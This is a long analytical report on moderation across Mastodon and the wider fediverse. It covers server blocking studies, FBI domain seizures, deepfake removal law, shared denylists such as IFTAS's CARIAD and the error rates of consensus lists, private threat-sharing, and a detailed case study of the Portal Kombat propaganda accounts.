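When Gab adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, it became the first very large server that many other operators wanted gone but could not shut down. Each operator had to decide separately whether to stay connected to it.

In early 2021, Gab was still the most rejected server that Hassan and colleagues found, ahead of a Pleroma server that 97 others had rejected. Operators also acted against Gab unusually fast, after an average of 19 days from first contact by Anaobi and colleagues' calculation, compared with 98.4 days for neckbeard.xyz, a controversial but less famous server. The 19-day average covers only servers that first connected with Gab after mid-December 2020. Gab had been on the network for more than a year by then, but these operators still took almost three weeks to act.

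Gab had plenty of members to talk to each other, so the blocks hurt it less than they would have hurt a small server. It was also easier to deal with than a spam server, because operators already knew its reputation and didn't have to detect it. A server full of generated accounts may look like any other small community until its members start to post.

### A year of blocks between Mastodon servers

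Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* that thousands of separate decisions like these did not leave the network in constant upheaval. For 5,413 Mastodon servers, they combined daily lists of blocks from August 2023 to July 2024 with a record of which servers' users followed each other.

On an average day the lists contained about 45,000 blocks. Only about 932 servers issued any during the year, while about 4,848 received at least one. Most operators therefore still left blocking to others, as on Pleroma three years earlier. Blocks fell from about 16% of the links between servers in the first months to about 10% in the last four. About 98.6% of the relationships between pairs of servers stayed the same from one day to the next. The overall pattern remained steady, although the servers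 doing the blocking kept changing.

Part of this stability comes from the method, because the researchers had only one snapshot of who followed whom, so those connections could not change in their data. The pattern of blocks, which they observed every day, was also stable when they averaged it over a few weeks.

They then simulated how a piece of information would spread. They divided the servers into those that blocked others and those that were mainly blocked. Within each group, a server could get the information from any connected server that had it. Between the groups, a server could get it only if a large enough share of its neighbours had it, on the assumption that people are slower to take up something from a community unlike their own.

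When information was certain to be passed on within a group, information that started among the blocking servers reached about 96% of them, and information that started among the blocked servers reached about 80% of that group. As the researchers raised the required share of neighbours, information stopped spreading from the blocked servers to the blocking ones before it stopped spreading the other way. When they replaced every block with an open connection, information spread further, but much of the separation remained because the two groups already had few follows between them.

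Arregui-García and colleagues conclude that local decisions isolate servers that violate norms without any central control. Their data support a weaker claim, since a server could be in the blocked group because a single operator disliked it. That group includes most of the servers studied, so it can't consist mainly of offenders. The simulation also models material that people choose to pass on. Spammers don't need followers, so a server's position in the follow network offers little protection against them, although a block does protect it if someone imposes it in time.

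### The server that the FBI seized

On 18 November 2026 the FBI seized the domain of a Mastodon server that, according to IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026), hosted explicit and potentially illegal content. *FBI stängde stor Mastodonsajt* (Anders_S, 2026) identifies the server as Baraag.net and reports that the seizure had no effect on the rest of the network because most of the fediverse had blocked the server for years.

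IFTAS reports that 92.6% of the services it monitors were already blocking the domain, and presents this as evidence that decentralized moderation works. IFTAS has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes a denylist, a shared list of domains it advises servers to limit or block, which included this domain. It also chose which services to monitor, and does not explain in its statement how it chose them.

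The figure is almost certainly too high for the network as a whole. In the study of Mastodon blocks, only about 932 of 5,413 servers (17%) had blocked anyone. Some servers keep their blocks private and others may have started blocking since 2024, but hardly enough to explain the difference. IFTAS probably monitors servers that are better run than average. These may well include most of the large ones, in which case the blocked server could not reach the great majority of people, even if it could still reach most servers.

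The server kept running despite the blocks. Hassan and colleagues had named baraag.net in 2021 as a candidate for a list of servers to block, so operators had known about it for at least five years. Its members could keep posting to each other and to any server that stayed connected. Blocking protected other people from seeing the material, but it could not help anyone harmed by its existence. Only a state with power over the domain and the machine could end that harm.

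State action can also harm bystanders. In May 2023 the FBI seized data belonging to Kolektiva, a server popular with anarchists, which had 36,463 users. FOSS Force (2023) reports that its administrators did not tell users until 1 July. Defederating from a server cuts its members off from the operator's own server, but it doesn't give the operator their private messages.

### Duties to remove intimate deepfakes

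An operator may be legally required to remove some AI-generated intimate images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts to give victims a way to request removal. The platform must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules against nonprofits as well as companies. The Act sets no minimum platform size, so it appears to cover a volunteer server that is open to the public.

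The law fits a federated network awkwardly because it treats each platform separately. Suppose someone posts a fake nude picture of Ana from server A and it reaches 300 other servers. If server A deletes the picture, copies may remain elsewhere, and Ana has to find each server that still has one and send its operator a new request. An operator who receives such a request can help by telling server A's operator as well as deleting the copy on their own server.

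Forty-eight hours is also a short time for a server whose only administrator may be on holiday. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, so a cautious volunteer has good reason to delete before checking. Someone could abuse this to get a legitimate picture removed. But a delay in removing a real intimate deepfake does much more harm than mistakenly deleting a legitimate picture, which the operator can restore the next day.

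When a host refuses requests to act, the remaining remedy is again seizure. In June 2026, TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported on sites that American authorities had shut down for publishing fake sexual images. In October, the US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced action against two more sites over child sexual abuse material and intimate images published without consent.

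Such cases can take a long time. *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes Virtualine, a hosting company that rented out servers and promised customers it would ignore complaints. In January 2026, authorities in three countries, an American child protection organisation and a victim's lawyer complained to Virtualine about a forum to which it had allegedly supplied an internet address. The FBI seized Virtualine's own domain at the end of October, about nine months later.

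### Connecting only to approved servers

All the measures so far assume that B accepts posts from any server until B's operator has a reason not to. She could instead refuse every server that she has not approved. Mastodon supports this, and its administration tools include lists of both allowed and blocked domains.

When servers need approval to connect, a new spam server can do no harm while the operator is asleep or away, whereas blocking always comes after the first messages have arrived. On Pleroma, it came months after first contact. Approval also makes members' private posts safer. One operator interviewed for *Trust and Friction* saw the main threat from other servers as the risk that private information from the operator's own server might end up on a badly secured one. A small community whose members mostly know each other, such as a school or Kingsbury's server, might need to approve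 only fifty servers and could check each one properly.

Approval would have stopped only some of the spam of 2026. It blocks servers that spammers set up themselves and abandoned servers that nobody would approve. But in October the messages came from hijacked accounts of real people, many on servers that any operator would have trusted. The campaign that brought mrfr to Kingsbury's server also used accounts on ordinary communities. Spammers can overrun a server the week after it is approved, and the operator who approved it then needs the same limits and blocks as everyone else.

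Requiring approval would mainly hurt people whose servers are not yet approved. Today, someone who sets up a server can follow people on most of the others within minutes. If every operator required approval, the newcomer would have to write to each of them. At five minutes per decision, the operators of some 11,500 Mastodon servers would have to spend about 960 hours of mostly volunteer time considering one new server. Rather than do that, they would approve the big servers they had heard of and leave the rest waiting, and people who wanted to be heard would open accounts on the big servers. Language models would make the queue worse, since a spammer can use them to generate a plausible community, with rules and a few weeks of conversation, as easily as a plausible application.

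Members also have to ask their operator and wait before they can follow anyone on an unapproved server. According to *Trust and Friction*, managing relations between servers is already hard work, even for operators who broadly agree with each other.

As a compromise, servers could limit unfamiliar servers until somebody has reviewed them, and block only those that misbehave. Ben could then follow his friend immediately, but strangers on a day-old server could not fill B's public feeds, and their messages would go to filtered notifications. New servers would still start at a disadvantage, but their members could make contacts one by one. For a community whose members face serious harassment, requiring approval for every server may be worth the isolation. If this became the norm, it would protect existing communities largely by making new ones very hard to start.

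## Sharing blocklists, warnings and moderators between servers

No operator can review every server on the network, but those who investigate can save others a lot of work by sharing what they find. Operators publish denylists, warn each other about new campaigns and, less often, help moderate each other's servers.

### How much work operators can take on

IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* covers 184 services with 290 moderators and about 7 million accounts, or roughly 42% of all known accounts on ActivityPub. There was about one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 the year before. IFTAS suggests that moderators may have quit, servers may have grown, or services of different sizes may have answered the survey. The ratio is a poor guide to a typical server, because 47% of respondents host fewer than 100 accounts. A server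 with 80 members has few people to supervise, but it can receive spam from the whole network.

The 2026 survey covered over 400 servers, which together host about a third of known fediverse accounts. According to Hof, 65% of the servers that gave financial figures ran at a loss. Their combined costs were €85,000 a month, against revenue of €37,000. In the previous year, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout and another 14% had burned out.

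These are not random samples. IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) explains that anyone who ran or moderated a community could take part during one month, every question was optional, and participants could pass the link to their peers. Exhausted operators may have been keen to describe their problems, or too tired to answer. People who had already closed their servers probably never saw the link. The true burnout rate could so be higher or lower than the surveys found. Comparing the two years is also risky. The 2026 survey covered more than twice as many servers but a smaller share of all accounts, so its typical respondent probably ran a smaller server.

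The surveys are better evidence that many operators want help. In 2026, 60% of respondents wanted shared services to handle defence against bots and spam. In 2025, 58% already used denylists, up from 50% a year earlier.

### How people make a denylist

A Mastodon denylist is usually a file with one domain per line, each with a recommended measure such as limiting or suspending the domain. An operator can import the whole file in a few minutes. The lists differ mainly in how their maintainers decide which domains to include.

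One way to share a blocklist is to rely on a single curator. For its Do Not Interact list, IFTAS investigates each domain by hand and labels it with the kind of harm it found. It includes only domains that it considers a significant risk and is extremely unlikely ever to remove. A single curator can act quickly and apply one standard throughout, but the list will reflect all of that curator's mistakes and blind spots.

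Another way to build a shared blocklist is to count how many established servers already block each domain. *CARIAD* (2024), IFTAS's draft policy for a list of the same name, uses large Mastodon servers as its reference. IFTAS chose servers that had been running for at least six months, had at least 3,000 active users a month and already blocked some domains. A domain became a candidate when at least 51% of these servers blocked it, and IFTAS reviewed each candidate before listing it. In a 60-day pilot, only three new domains qualified, two for illegal content and one for spam. The method therefore suits long-standing offenders better than new spam servers, which will probably have stopped sending before half of the reference servers have blocked them.

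The third approach is to publish criteria and test each server against them. IFTAS does this for its Abandoned and Unmanaged Domain list, which covers dedicated spam servers, abandoned servers that still let people sign up, and servers that leave known spam accounts in place. IFTAS first reports the spam accounts to the server. If nothing changes after seven days, it messages the operator, and a week later it sends an email. After another week without an answer or any improvement, it considers listing the domain. It may recommend a limit if real people still use the server, or suspension if it mostly hosts bots.

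The procedure takes at least 22 days, although a server that publishes no contact details may be listed sooner. This gives an operator who was on holiday a fair chance to respond. The procedure would have been too slow to stop the spam wave of February 2024, but it could have removed many of the neglected servers that the spammer later used.

Criteria can also be crude. IFTAS links to another project's list of every server with open registration and more than 10,000 users. A program updates it hourly. The list includes well-moderated servers as well as neglected ones, so an operator who blocked everything on it would cut her members off from many harmless people.

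Some operators use less formal sources. Anyone can post a warning under the hashtag #FediBlock, so warnings can spread quickly, but readers have to check each accusation themselves. Fediseer, a free service, lets operators vouch for other servers or publicly censure them. Other operators can then build a list from the judgements of those they trust. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse News*, reports that PeerTube now lets operators subscribe to shared denylists and keyword lists. A keyword list can catch a spammer who moves to a new domain, but it can also catch people discussing the spam.

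### When ten servers agree

A consensus list can be far more accurate than any of the servers behind it, provided that they make their mistakes separately. Take ten reference servers, each of which wrongly blocks 10% of innocent domains, and a rule that six of them must block a domain before it goes on the list. If their errors are independent, the probability that an innocent domain is listed is

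P(at least 6 of 10) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 10.

This comes to 0.000147, or about 0.015%. Of 10,000 innocent domains, the list would contain one or two.

If all ten servers copy their blocks from the same source, their apparent agreement reflects one person's decision. They are all right or all wrong about each domain, so the list contains 10% of innocent domains, or 1,000 out of 10,000.

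Partial copying also makes false listings much more likely. If five servers copy one source and the other five decide for themselves, an innocent domain is listed when the source and at least one of the independent servers are wrong. The probability of this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^5), or 4.1%, almost 280 times the figure for ten independent servers.

The table adds two stricter rules. The last column supposes that each server independently blocks a truly harmful domain 70% of the time.

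| Servers that must agree | Innocent domains listed out of 10,000, all independent | Five servers copy one source | All copy one source | Harmful domains listed, all independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1.5 | 410 | 1,000 | 85% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.09 | 81 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.004 | 9 | 1,000 | 38% |

Requiring more servers to agree before a domain is blocked helps a great deal when only some of them copy their blocklists from others, but it doesn't help when all of them do. It also leaves more of the harmful domains unblocked.

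In 2024 IFTAS barred its reference servers from importing CARIAD through FediCheck, the service that distributed it, since a server that blocked a domain for being on the list would later count as evidence for keeping it there. There was little sign of wholesale copying at the time. Only one domain was on every reference server's blocklist, and more than half of the servers shared fewer than 10% of the blocks that IFTAS observed. But CARIAD has since become a public file that any reference server can download. Reference servers can also import a different list that several others use.

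Servers can make the same mistake without copying each other, because their operators think alike. IFTAS warns that its reference servers are in North America, Western Europe and Southeast Asia and that the list favours "white and global north speech and prejudices". It adds that large servers are generally reluctant to block others but less hesitant to block a server with few accounts. The sum above does not protect a small community that several of them misunderstand in the same way.

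A blocklist based on consensus can also include servers blocked for reasons unrelated to spam. In 2026 the list included threads.net, the domain of Meta's social network Threads, because so many servers had blocked it. IFTAS tells operators who want contact with Threads to allow it explicitly before they import the file. An operator who misses this note could permanently erase every follow between their members and people on Threads.

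### The changes of September 2026

CARIAD used to have its own web service. In July 2026, IFTAS announced that it was shutting the service down and would replace it with downloadable files. It told operators to stop using the service immediately because it was broken.

Under the arrangement IFTAS described in September, operators can choose a version of CARIAD that requires 51%, 66% or 80% of reference servers to agree. With ten reference servers, that would mean six, seven or eight. A new Omnibus file combines the 51% version with the Do Not Interact list and the list of abandoned servers. Operators can also subscribe through FIRES, a system Emelia Smith developed for distributing moderation data, which lets their software fetch updates. IFTAS planned to stop updating the old CARIAD file on 30 September.

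An operator who blocks servers outright might use the 80% version, while one who only limits them might accept the 51% version, because a mistaken limit does little harm. The Omnibus file is more convenient but riskier, because it includes any domain that appears on at least one of its three lists, so it combines their mistakes. Requiring agreement between lists would filter out some of these mistakes. CARIAD includes everything on the Do Not Interact list, whether or not any reference server blocks it, so the low error rates in the table do not apply to those entries.

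Subscriptions also address a weakness of plain files. When a curator removes a domain from a list, an operator who imported an earlier version still has the block. Importing the new file does not lift it, because Mastodon adds the file's domains without removing existing blocks. The operator has to compare the two versions and remove the block by hand. A wrongly listed server can therefore win its appeal and remain blocked on hundreds of servers whose operators never hear about the decision.

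But an operator who subscribes accepts changes she has not seen. The maintainers of gardenfence, a list of 147 domains in January 2026, encourage operators to review it before importing it, and warn that the review will expose them to hate speech and explicit images. At three minutes per domain, the review would take more than seven hours, and many operators import lists because they do not have that much time.

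### Warning other operators without informing the spammer

Denylists work on whole domains, so they are little use against bots that sign up on ordinary servers or spammers who hijack accounts there. In those cases, operators need to tell each other how to recognise the accounts and what to change. IFTAS publishes some identifying signs, such as text that recurs in spammers' usernames.

For more sensitive information, IFTAS runs a group modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) that banks and other industries use to exchange warnings about attacks. *Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (SW-ISAC)* explains that membership is by invitation and that any member can nominate someone. Members include operators, security specialists, software developers and hosting companies, and they need the encrypted messaging app Signal. The group handles spam, coordinated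 manipulation, disinformation, synthetic media, illegal images and attacks on servers. At launch it did not cover phishing or account takeovers, which became urgent in October 2026.

Members mark information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify who may receive it. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What it might suit |
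|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the conversation | The identity of a member whose account somebody hijacked |
| Amber + Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Details of a break-in at one server |
| Amber | The organisation and its clients, if they need it | A flaw that a hosting company must fix for its customers |
| Green | Others in the community, but not through public channels | A pattern that currently identifies a spammer's accounts |
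| Clear | Anyone | Advice to turn on two-factor authentication |

There is also a public mailing list, described in IFTAS's *SW-ISAC Announce*, that anyone can join and read, although only its managers can post. The list is useful to operators who know nobody in the closed group, but also to spammers, who can subscribe too.

During the Boom Protocol sign-up attack in September 2026, IFTAS asked operators to share specifics only in private channels. Yet directly below this request, it reproduced one operator's post giving his exact blocking rule, including the program name the attacker's script announced when it connected. Changing that name takes one line of code. The operator had already made the post public, so IFTAS may have done little harm by repeating it, but an attacker reading its advice no longer had to search for the post.

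In October, when hijacked accounts were sending links to malware, IFTAS publicly collected technical advice. The operator of infosec.exchange shared a database command that resets the passwords of accounts nobody has used for six months, unless they have extra login protection. Another operator shared a command that searches for posts since 15 October that mention at least ten people and contain the word "google".

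An attacker gains almost nothing by learning about the first of these two commands, because the stolen passwords stop working either way. But if he learns about the second, he can avoid detection by mentioning nine people at a time or using a different link. Operators can therefore publish defences that remove an opportunity, such as password resets, and keep quiet about those that rely on a habit the attacker can change. Secrecy was less valuable for the October campaign than for sign-ups, because everyone who received the campaign's messages could see its habits.

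When a defence does rely on secrecy, the choice between publishing it and sharing it privately depends on how many servers it would reach and how long it would work. A private fix that protects 200 servers for ten days and a public one that protects 2,000 servers for one day both provide 2,000 server-days of protection. Publishing is much better if the attacker needs a week to adapt and probably worse if it takes only hours, but operators seldom know how quickly that will happen.

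Private warnings are slow to reach operators without contacts, such as someone who set up a server last month and belongs to no Signal group. To reduce this problem, those issuing a warning could immediately announce publicly that an attack is under way and suggest general measures, such as closing sign-ups for a few days. They could then offer the details to operators who ask and can show which server they run. This check would keep out casual eavesdroppers, but not spammers who run their own servers.

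### Moderators from other servers

Hof reports that 67% of respondents to the 2026 survey wanted tools to give people they trust on other servers some form of moderator access. Operators said that being able to step away and rely on someone else to take over was an important protection for them.

Time zones are one reason to share moderators. In 2025, only 16.8% of services had moderation around the clock. Moderators on small servers in Wales, Canada and New Zealand could cover each other's nights without working longer hours. Sharing moderators would also reduce the risk that a server is left unattended because its only administrator is ill.

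A Mastodon moderator can already help on another server if its operator gives her an account with the necessary permissions, but she has to log in to each server separately. Tools that combined the moderation queues would save time and might reveal that the same campaign had reached several servers. They would also make a stolen password more damaging, because the thief could suspend people on every server she moderates.

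Members might also object, because reports can contain private conversations. Someone who joined a small queer community because she trusted its two moderators did not agree to let a stranger in another country read those conversations. An operator could limit outside helpers to obvious spam, or allow them only to freeze accounts, which a local moderator could undo in the morning.

Outside moderators would need written rules more than local ones do. In IFTAS's 2025 survey, over 40% of respondents who had at least two moderators gave them no formal guidance, and two thirds of the teams had no agreement about who was responsible for what. Colleagues who have worked together for years may manage without either, but an outside moderator needs both, for example to handle a reported post containing a reclaimed slur when no local moderator is awake to ask.

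### The case for collective security

*Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024) argues that operators working separately cannot deal with spam and coordinated manipulation, however diligent they are. Yoel Roth used to lead trust and safety at Twitter, where a single team could see every account.

The argument starts from a distinction between what posts contain and how accounts behave. One of the best-known Russian propaganda accounts on Twitter in 2016 posed as an African-American woman called Crystal Johnson. Most of its posts were true, so checking them one by one would not have exposed it. To detect such campaigns, companies compare many accounts and track the same groups for years, learning how they operate and what deters them.

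No operator on a federated network sees all the accounts. If operators don't share what they learn, a coordinated group can use the same methods again and again. Roth and Lai call spam, coordinated manipulation and similar conduct "collective security risks" because one weakly defended server creates work for all the others.

They propose four remedies: permanent institutions for shared responses to the worst harms, transparent rules for governing those institutions, investment in open-source tools, and data sharing between servers. They see shared denylists as a useful first step that could grow into a way to exchange moderation decisions and information about threats.

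Roth and Lai base their diagnosis on a comparison of several platforms' moderation tools and policies and on group interviews with 32 developers, maintainers, researchers and moderators. Most of the federated platforms' tools were less developed than those of the big companies. This shows that operators lacked tools, but Roth and Lai did not measure how much spam or manipulation reached users, so their study cannot show that people on federated networks saw more of it. A small network may attract less manipulation because it has fewer people to manipulate. The bulk sign-ups and hijacked accounts of 2026 support the argument more directly, because operators learned useful defences from each other within hours that few would have worked out alone.

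### The fear of an unelected centre

Some operators think shared services would bring back the central authority they joined the fediverse to escape. IFTAS received a few such comments in its 2025 survey. One respondent accused IFTAS of "building mechanisms for government/corporate control", and another called services that scan for child abuse images a data grab.

The serious argument behind these complaints is that operators are short of time, so many will import a respected list without reading it. Once enough of them do, the curator can cut a server off from much of the network, although nobody gave her that power and the server's members have no vote. More operators will rely on a more accurate list, so each remaining mistake will do more harm. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), a conference session announcement, describes the same tension, calling it a fundamental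 challenge for both ActivityPub and the AT Protocol to provide safe spaces while decentralising power.

IFTAS replies that everything it offers is opt-in and transparent, and describes its role as "to support, not control". Operators can ignore its lists, change individual entries or drop them, which they couldn't do with a ban imposed by a company that ran the whole network. But IFTAS also says that some fediverse programs offer its lists as default options, and people tend to keep defaults. Anaobi and colleagues found that two thirds of Pleroma servers used only the policies enabled by default. A list that a program applies unless the operator objects would be used almost universally, even if it were called opt-in. Operators have a real choice if the program only suggests the list during installation.

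Appeals are a second safeguard. The operator of a listed server can ask IFTAS to remove the server from a list for free. IFTAS usually answers requests about CARIAD within three business days. The operator must write in English, from an address connected with the server, and show that the problem has been fixed. This is quicker and clearer than writing to hundreds of operators, but it puts speakers of other languages at a disadvantage. It also works better for servers that had a spam problem than for those listed by mistake, which have nothing to fix. IFTAS hears the appeals itself, so nobody independent reviews its decisions.

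Operators who are unhappy with one blocklist can switch to another. In 2025 respondents named six common sources of denylists, including IFTAS, Fediseer and #FediBlock, and no published figure shows that any one of them dominates. But competing lists protect a wrongly blocked server only if their makers investigate separately. The Oliphant project's "unified" list, for example, merges files from other sources. A mistake can spread from one list to the next until it looks like common knowledge, as in the example of ten servers copying one source.

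The critics' case is therefore weak against a list that an operator reads and edits, but much stronger against automatic subscriptions to a combined file. It would help to require agreement among lists that don't copy each other, publish the evidence for each entry, and let someone outside IFTAS hear appeals. All of this takes work, but IFTAS thinks the alternative may be worse. Its 2025 report warns that operators who cannot handle the volume may standardise on a few moderation services backed by large companies.

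Sharing through informal contacts would not avoid the problem either. Influence would lie with whoever had the most followers or belonged to the right chat group, and a server that lost its connections because of a rumour would have no one to appeal to.

### If IFTAS closed

At the start of 2026, IFTAS had one full-time staff member, who was unpaid. It described itself as critically underfunded and had already stopped some services to focus on advocacy and coordination. It still maintained its lists and published alerts, but the failure of the CARIAD web service that summer shows how easily shared infrastructure can disappear.

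If IFTAS closed, most servers would be unaffected at first, because the blocks their operators have imported are stored on their own machines and would keep working. This is an advantage of sharing files over having every server query a central service each time a message arrives.

The lists would then slowly go out of date. New spam servers would be missing, and old entries would stay even after a domain had a new owner. An innocent person who bought a listed domain would be blocked on many servers, with nobody left to correct the entry. Operators who rely on automatic updates might not realise that the updates had stopped, since a list would also stay unchanged in a week without new spammers.

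Subscriptions create a more serious risk, because a spammer who bought the IFTAS domain after it expired could publish a new file at the old address. Servers that still fetched the file automatically might block large parts of the fediverse. Operators can guard against this by keeping a dated copy of the last good list and requiring approval before their software applies an unusually large change. Curators can also sign their files so that a new owner of the domain can't pass off his own list as theirs.

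The people would be harder to replace than the lists. Members of the Signal group could stay in touch, and other projects could take over the lists, some of which IFTAS already distributes through Pelago, a service run by the Oliphant project. But somebody would still have to check abandoned servers week after week, answer appeals and decide which warnings to trust. The people who could do this are mostly volunteers who also run their own servers.

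Steadier funding would make this work less dependent on one person, and public institutions were among the possible supporters named at the FediDay session. A government grant could pay for a second member of staff. But it would also give the respondent who feared government control more reason for concern, unless it came with a firm guarantee that the government would have no say over the lists.

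## A case from start to finish: the Portal Kombat accounts

In September 2025 IFTAS began tracking a propaganda campaign whose operators opened more than 2,500 accounts on Mastodon servers and, in November 2026, turned to the AT Protocol. No other manipulation campaign on these networks has such a detailed public record. The operators were more patient than the spammers of 2026, and most of the usual defences worked poorly against them.

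### The websites behind the name

IFTAS attributes the accounts to the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a large group of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM (2024), the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network and found that its sites only republished content from pro-Russian social media accounts, Russian news agencies and official local websites.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst examined the sites' technical traces, which led to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). TigerWeb has been under European Union sanctions since July 2025. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts over 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 websites in 47 languages. The sites published about 18,600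 articles a day in 2025 and about 17,300 a day in the first ten months of 2026, so the sanctions made little difference to their output.

### Who ran the Mastodon accounts

The link between these websites and the Mastodon accounts is less certain. IFTAS's first public warning, *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025), said only that the accounts "may be connected" to the Pravda network. By December 2026 IFTAS was stating the connection as a fact, without publishing its evidence.

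CheckFirst's *Roska Bridge* (2026) describes what look like the same accounts, since they used the same route from Mastodon to Bluesky and had been active since at least September 2025. But it treats them as a separate operation with its own name. According to the paper, the posts came from the Pravda sites as well as the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram. CheckFirst has tracked the Pravda websites for years, so its use of a separate name is some evidence that the operation is distinct.

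There is strong evidence that somebody coordinated the accounts and used them for Russian propaganda. The evidence that the group behind the websites also ran the accounts is weaker, because anyone can copy posts from a public website. IFTAS keeps some of its indicators private and may know more than it has published. A moderator doesn't need to know who runs the accounts, since impersonating news outlets and pretending to be unrelated break most servers' rules either way.

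### A few accounts on each server

IFTAS started tracking on 15 September 2025 and published its warning on 5 October. The table shows how many accounts it knew of on later dates. The daily averages measure how fast IFTAS found accounts, which may differ from how fast they were created.

| Date | Accounts known | Average found per day since the previous date | What IFTAS did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | 571 | 14 | Published a list of servers to limit or block |
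| 21 November 2025 | Over 750 | 7 | Stopped updating its daily list of accounts and concentrated on neglected servers |
| 16 January 2026 | Over 1,400 | 12 | Stopped reporting accounts one by one and offered operators a database |
| 17 April 2026 | 2,500 | 12 | Published the list of accounts it was monitoring |

By 29 May, the accounts were spread over 180 servers, according to a post by IFTAS. That is an average of 14 per server in more than eight months, or one new account every two or three weeks. The distribution was uneven, and IFTAS described some neglected servers as completely dominated by the accounts. But the situation on a typical server was very close to the invented case of 600 accounts on 120 servers, where no operator sees enough to become suspicious.

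Rate limits didn't work against this because they are designed to stop bursts of sign-ups. Someone who opens five accounts a day will never reach a cap of ten sign-ups an hour. IFTAS gives the same warning to the AT Protocol hosts that the campaign has targeted since November 2026, where operators can expect a handful of new accounts each day.

After registration, the accounts usually posted nothing for up to a week, and sometimes longer, so a moderator who watched newcomers for only a few days would have seen nothing wrong. The mrfr account on Kyle Kingsbury's server, by contrast, gave itself away within hours. Some of the accounts then posed as the BBC, Euronews or the Russian exile outlet Meduza, which made their links to Telegram channels look more credible. The accounts often posted in the main language of their server.

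The accounts also followed each other, which spread their posts automatically. If accounts on 180 servers all follow one another, a single post reaches the federated timelines of all 180 servers before any real person has chosen to read it.

This habit could defeat even the careful script at chaos.social, which does not automatically suspend accounts that a member follows. If one propaganda account had joined that server, the accounts it followed on other servers would have been safe from automatic suspension.

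IFTAS reported in May 2026 that the accounts were also creating unlimited invitation links for more bots to use. An operator who discovers the campaign and closes public registration may therefore still admit its accounts. She also has to cancel existing invitations and restrict who can issue new ones.

### A pattern visible on Bluesky

Before following anyone else, many of the accounts followed a bridge, a service that copies posts from one protocol to the other. A Mastodon user who follows the bridge's account gets a mirror account on Bluesky, where people can read the same posts.

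The bridge gave the campaign a second audience, but it also helped expose the campaign. An operator with one of these accounts on her server sees only one slightly odd member. On Bluesky, the mirrors of accounts from many servers are on one network, where anybody can compare them. IFTAS found that identical usernames, posting schedules and themes were easier to see there. A research team called Antibot4Navalny was already watching the mirrors and told IFTAS about affected servers that IFTAS had missed. If the campaign had stayed on Mastodon, the researchers would have had to collect the same evidence from each server.

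Bluesky's moderators could act only against the mirrors. They removed some, according to CheckFirst, but the original accounts remained on Mastodon and kept posting.

Most of the signs that IFTAS published concern the accounts' behaviour. They include following the bridge first, registering with a disposable email address, using a profile text that does not suit the account, and publishing posts that stop mid-sentence. A moderator can check the first two before an account has posted anything. The method seems to have been accurate. IFTAS's *Suspected Portal Kombat Accounts* lists 14 false positives among 2,140 accounts as of April 2026, or 0.7%. But IFTAS relies on server operators to report mistakes, and the operator of an abandoned server will not report them, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher.

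### From reporting accounts to listing servers

IFTAS first asked the operators of affected servers to remove the accounts. But reporting an account by hand takes much longer than opening one. At five minutes each, tracking and reporting 2,500 accounts would take more than 200 hours. IFTAS had one unpaid full-time staff member, so in January 2026 it stopped reporting accounts individually. By May it was again reporting every account it found, possibly because it had automated some of the work.

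About 60% of the known accounts had been suspended by then. A reader asked IFTAS how a decentralised system would react to a deliberate attack by an authoritarian state. In an undated reply, IFTAS answered "Not very well". It said that roughly 40% of the accounts remained online and were posting in the thousands, and that only about 5% of servers had blocked the known sources.

A suspension rate of 60% is respectable for a network run mainly by volunteers. But the remaining accounts were concentrated on servers whose operators did not answer or did not want to act, so more reports would not have helped. IFTAS therefore began adding the servers themselves to its denylist of abandoned and unmanaged domains. In May, it estimated that the list would limit or suspend most of the accounts still online, but only for people on servers that used it.

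### Why neglected servers stay connected

IFTAS found that about 5% of servers had blocked the neglected servers in this campaign, but that 92.6% of the services it monitors were blocking the server whose domain the FBI seized in November 2026.

Part of the gap comes from counting different servers. The 92.6% may leave out the many operators who never block anyone, since the services observed for IFTAS's *CARIAD Denylist* must already block some domains, according to that document. If the 5% is a share of all servers, and all of that 5% are among the 17% that had blocked any other server in the 2023–24 study, then about 29% of the operators who block anyone had blocked the neglected servers. This rough estimate uses figures from different dates, but it suggests a threefold difference, compared with more than eighteenfold in the raw figures.

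The rest of the gap has several causes. The seized server had a single domain and a reputation going back at least five years. An operator could learn in a minute what it hosted, and few of her members would have missed it. A neglected server may have been an ordinary small community until its operator lost interest. Most people have never heard of it, and there may be a hundred more like it.

A neglected server may still have real members, who may not know that their operator has gone. Under the procedure in IFTAS's *Abandoned and Unmanaged Domain (AUD) Denylist*, the accounts can usually keep posting for three weeks while IFTAS tries to reach the operator.

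A neglected server can also recover, whereas nobody expected the seized one to change. In October 2024, SW-ISAC's *Abandoned Servers Continuing to Spam Direct Mentions* (2024), a warning from IFTAS's information-sharing group, named six servers and recommended blocking them until somebody started running them again. Operators who followed the advice had to remember to check whether that had happened.

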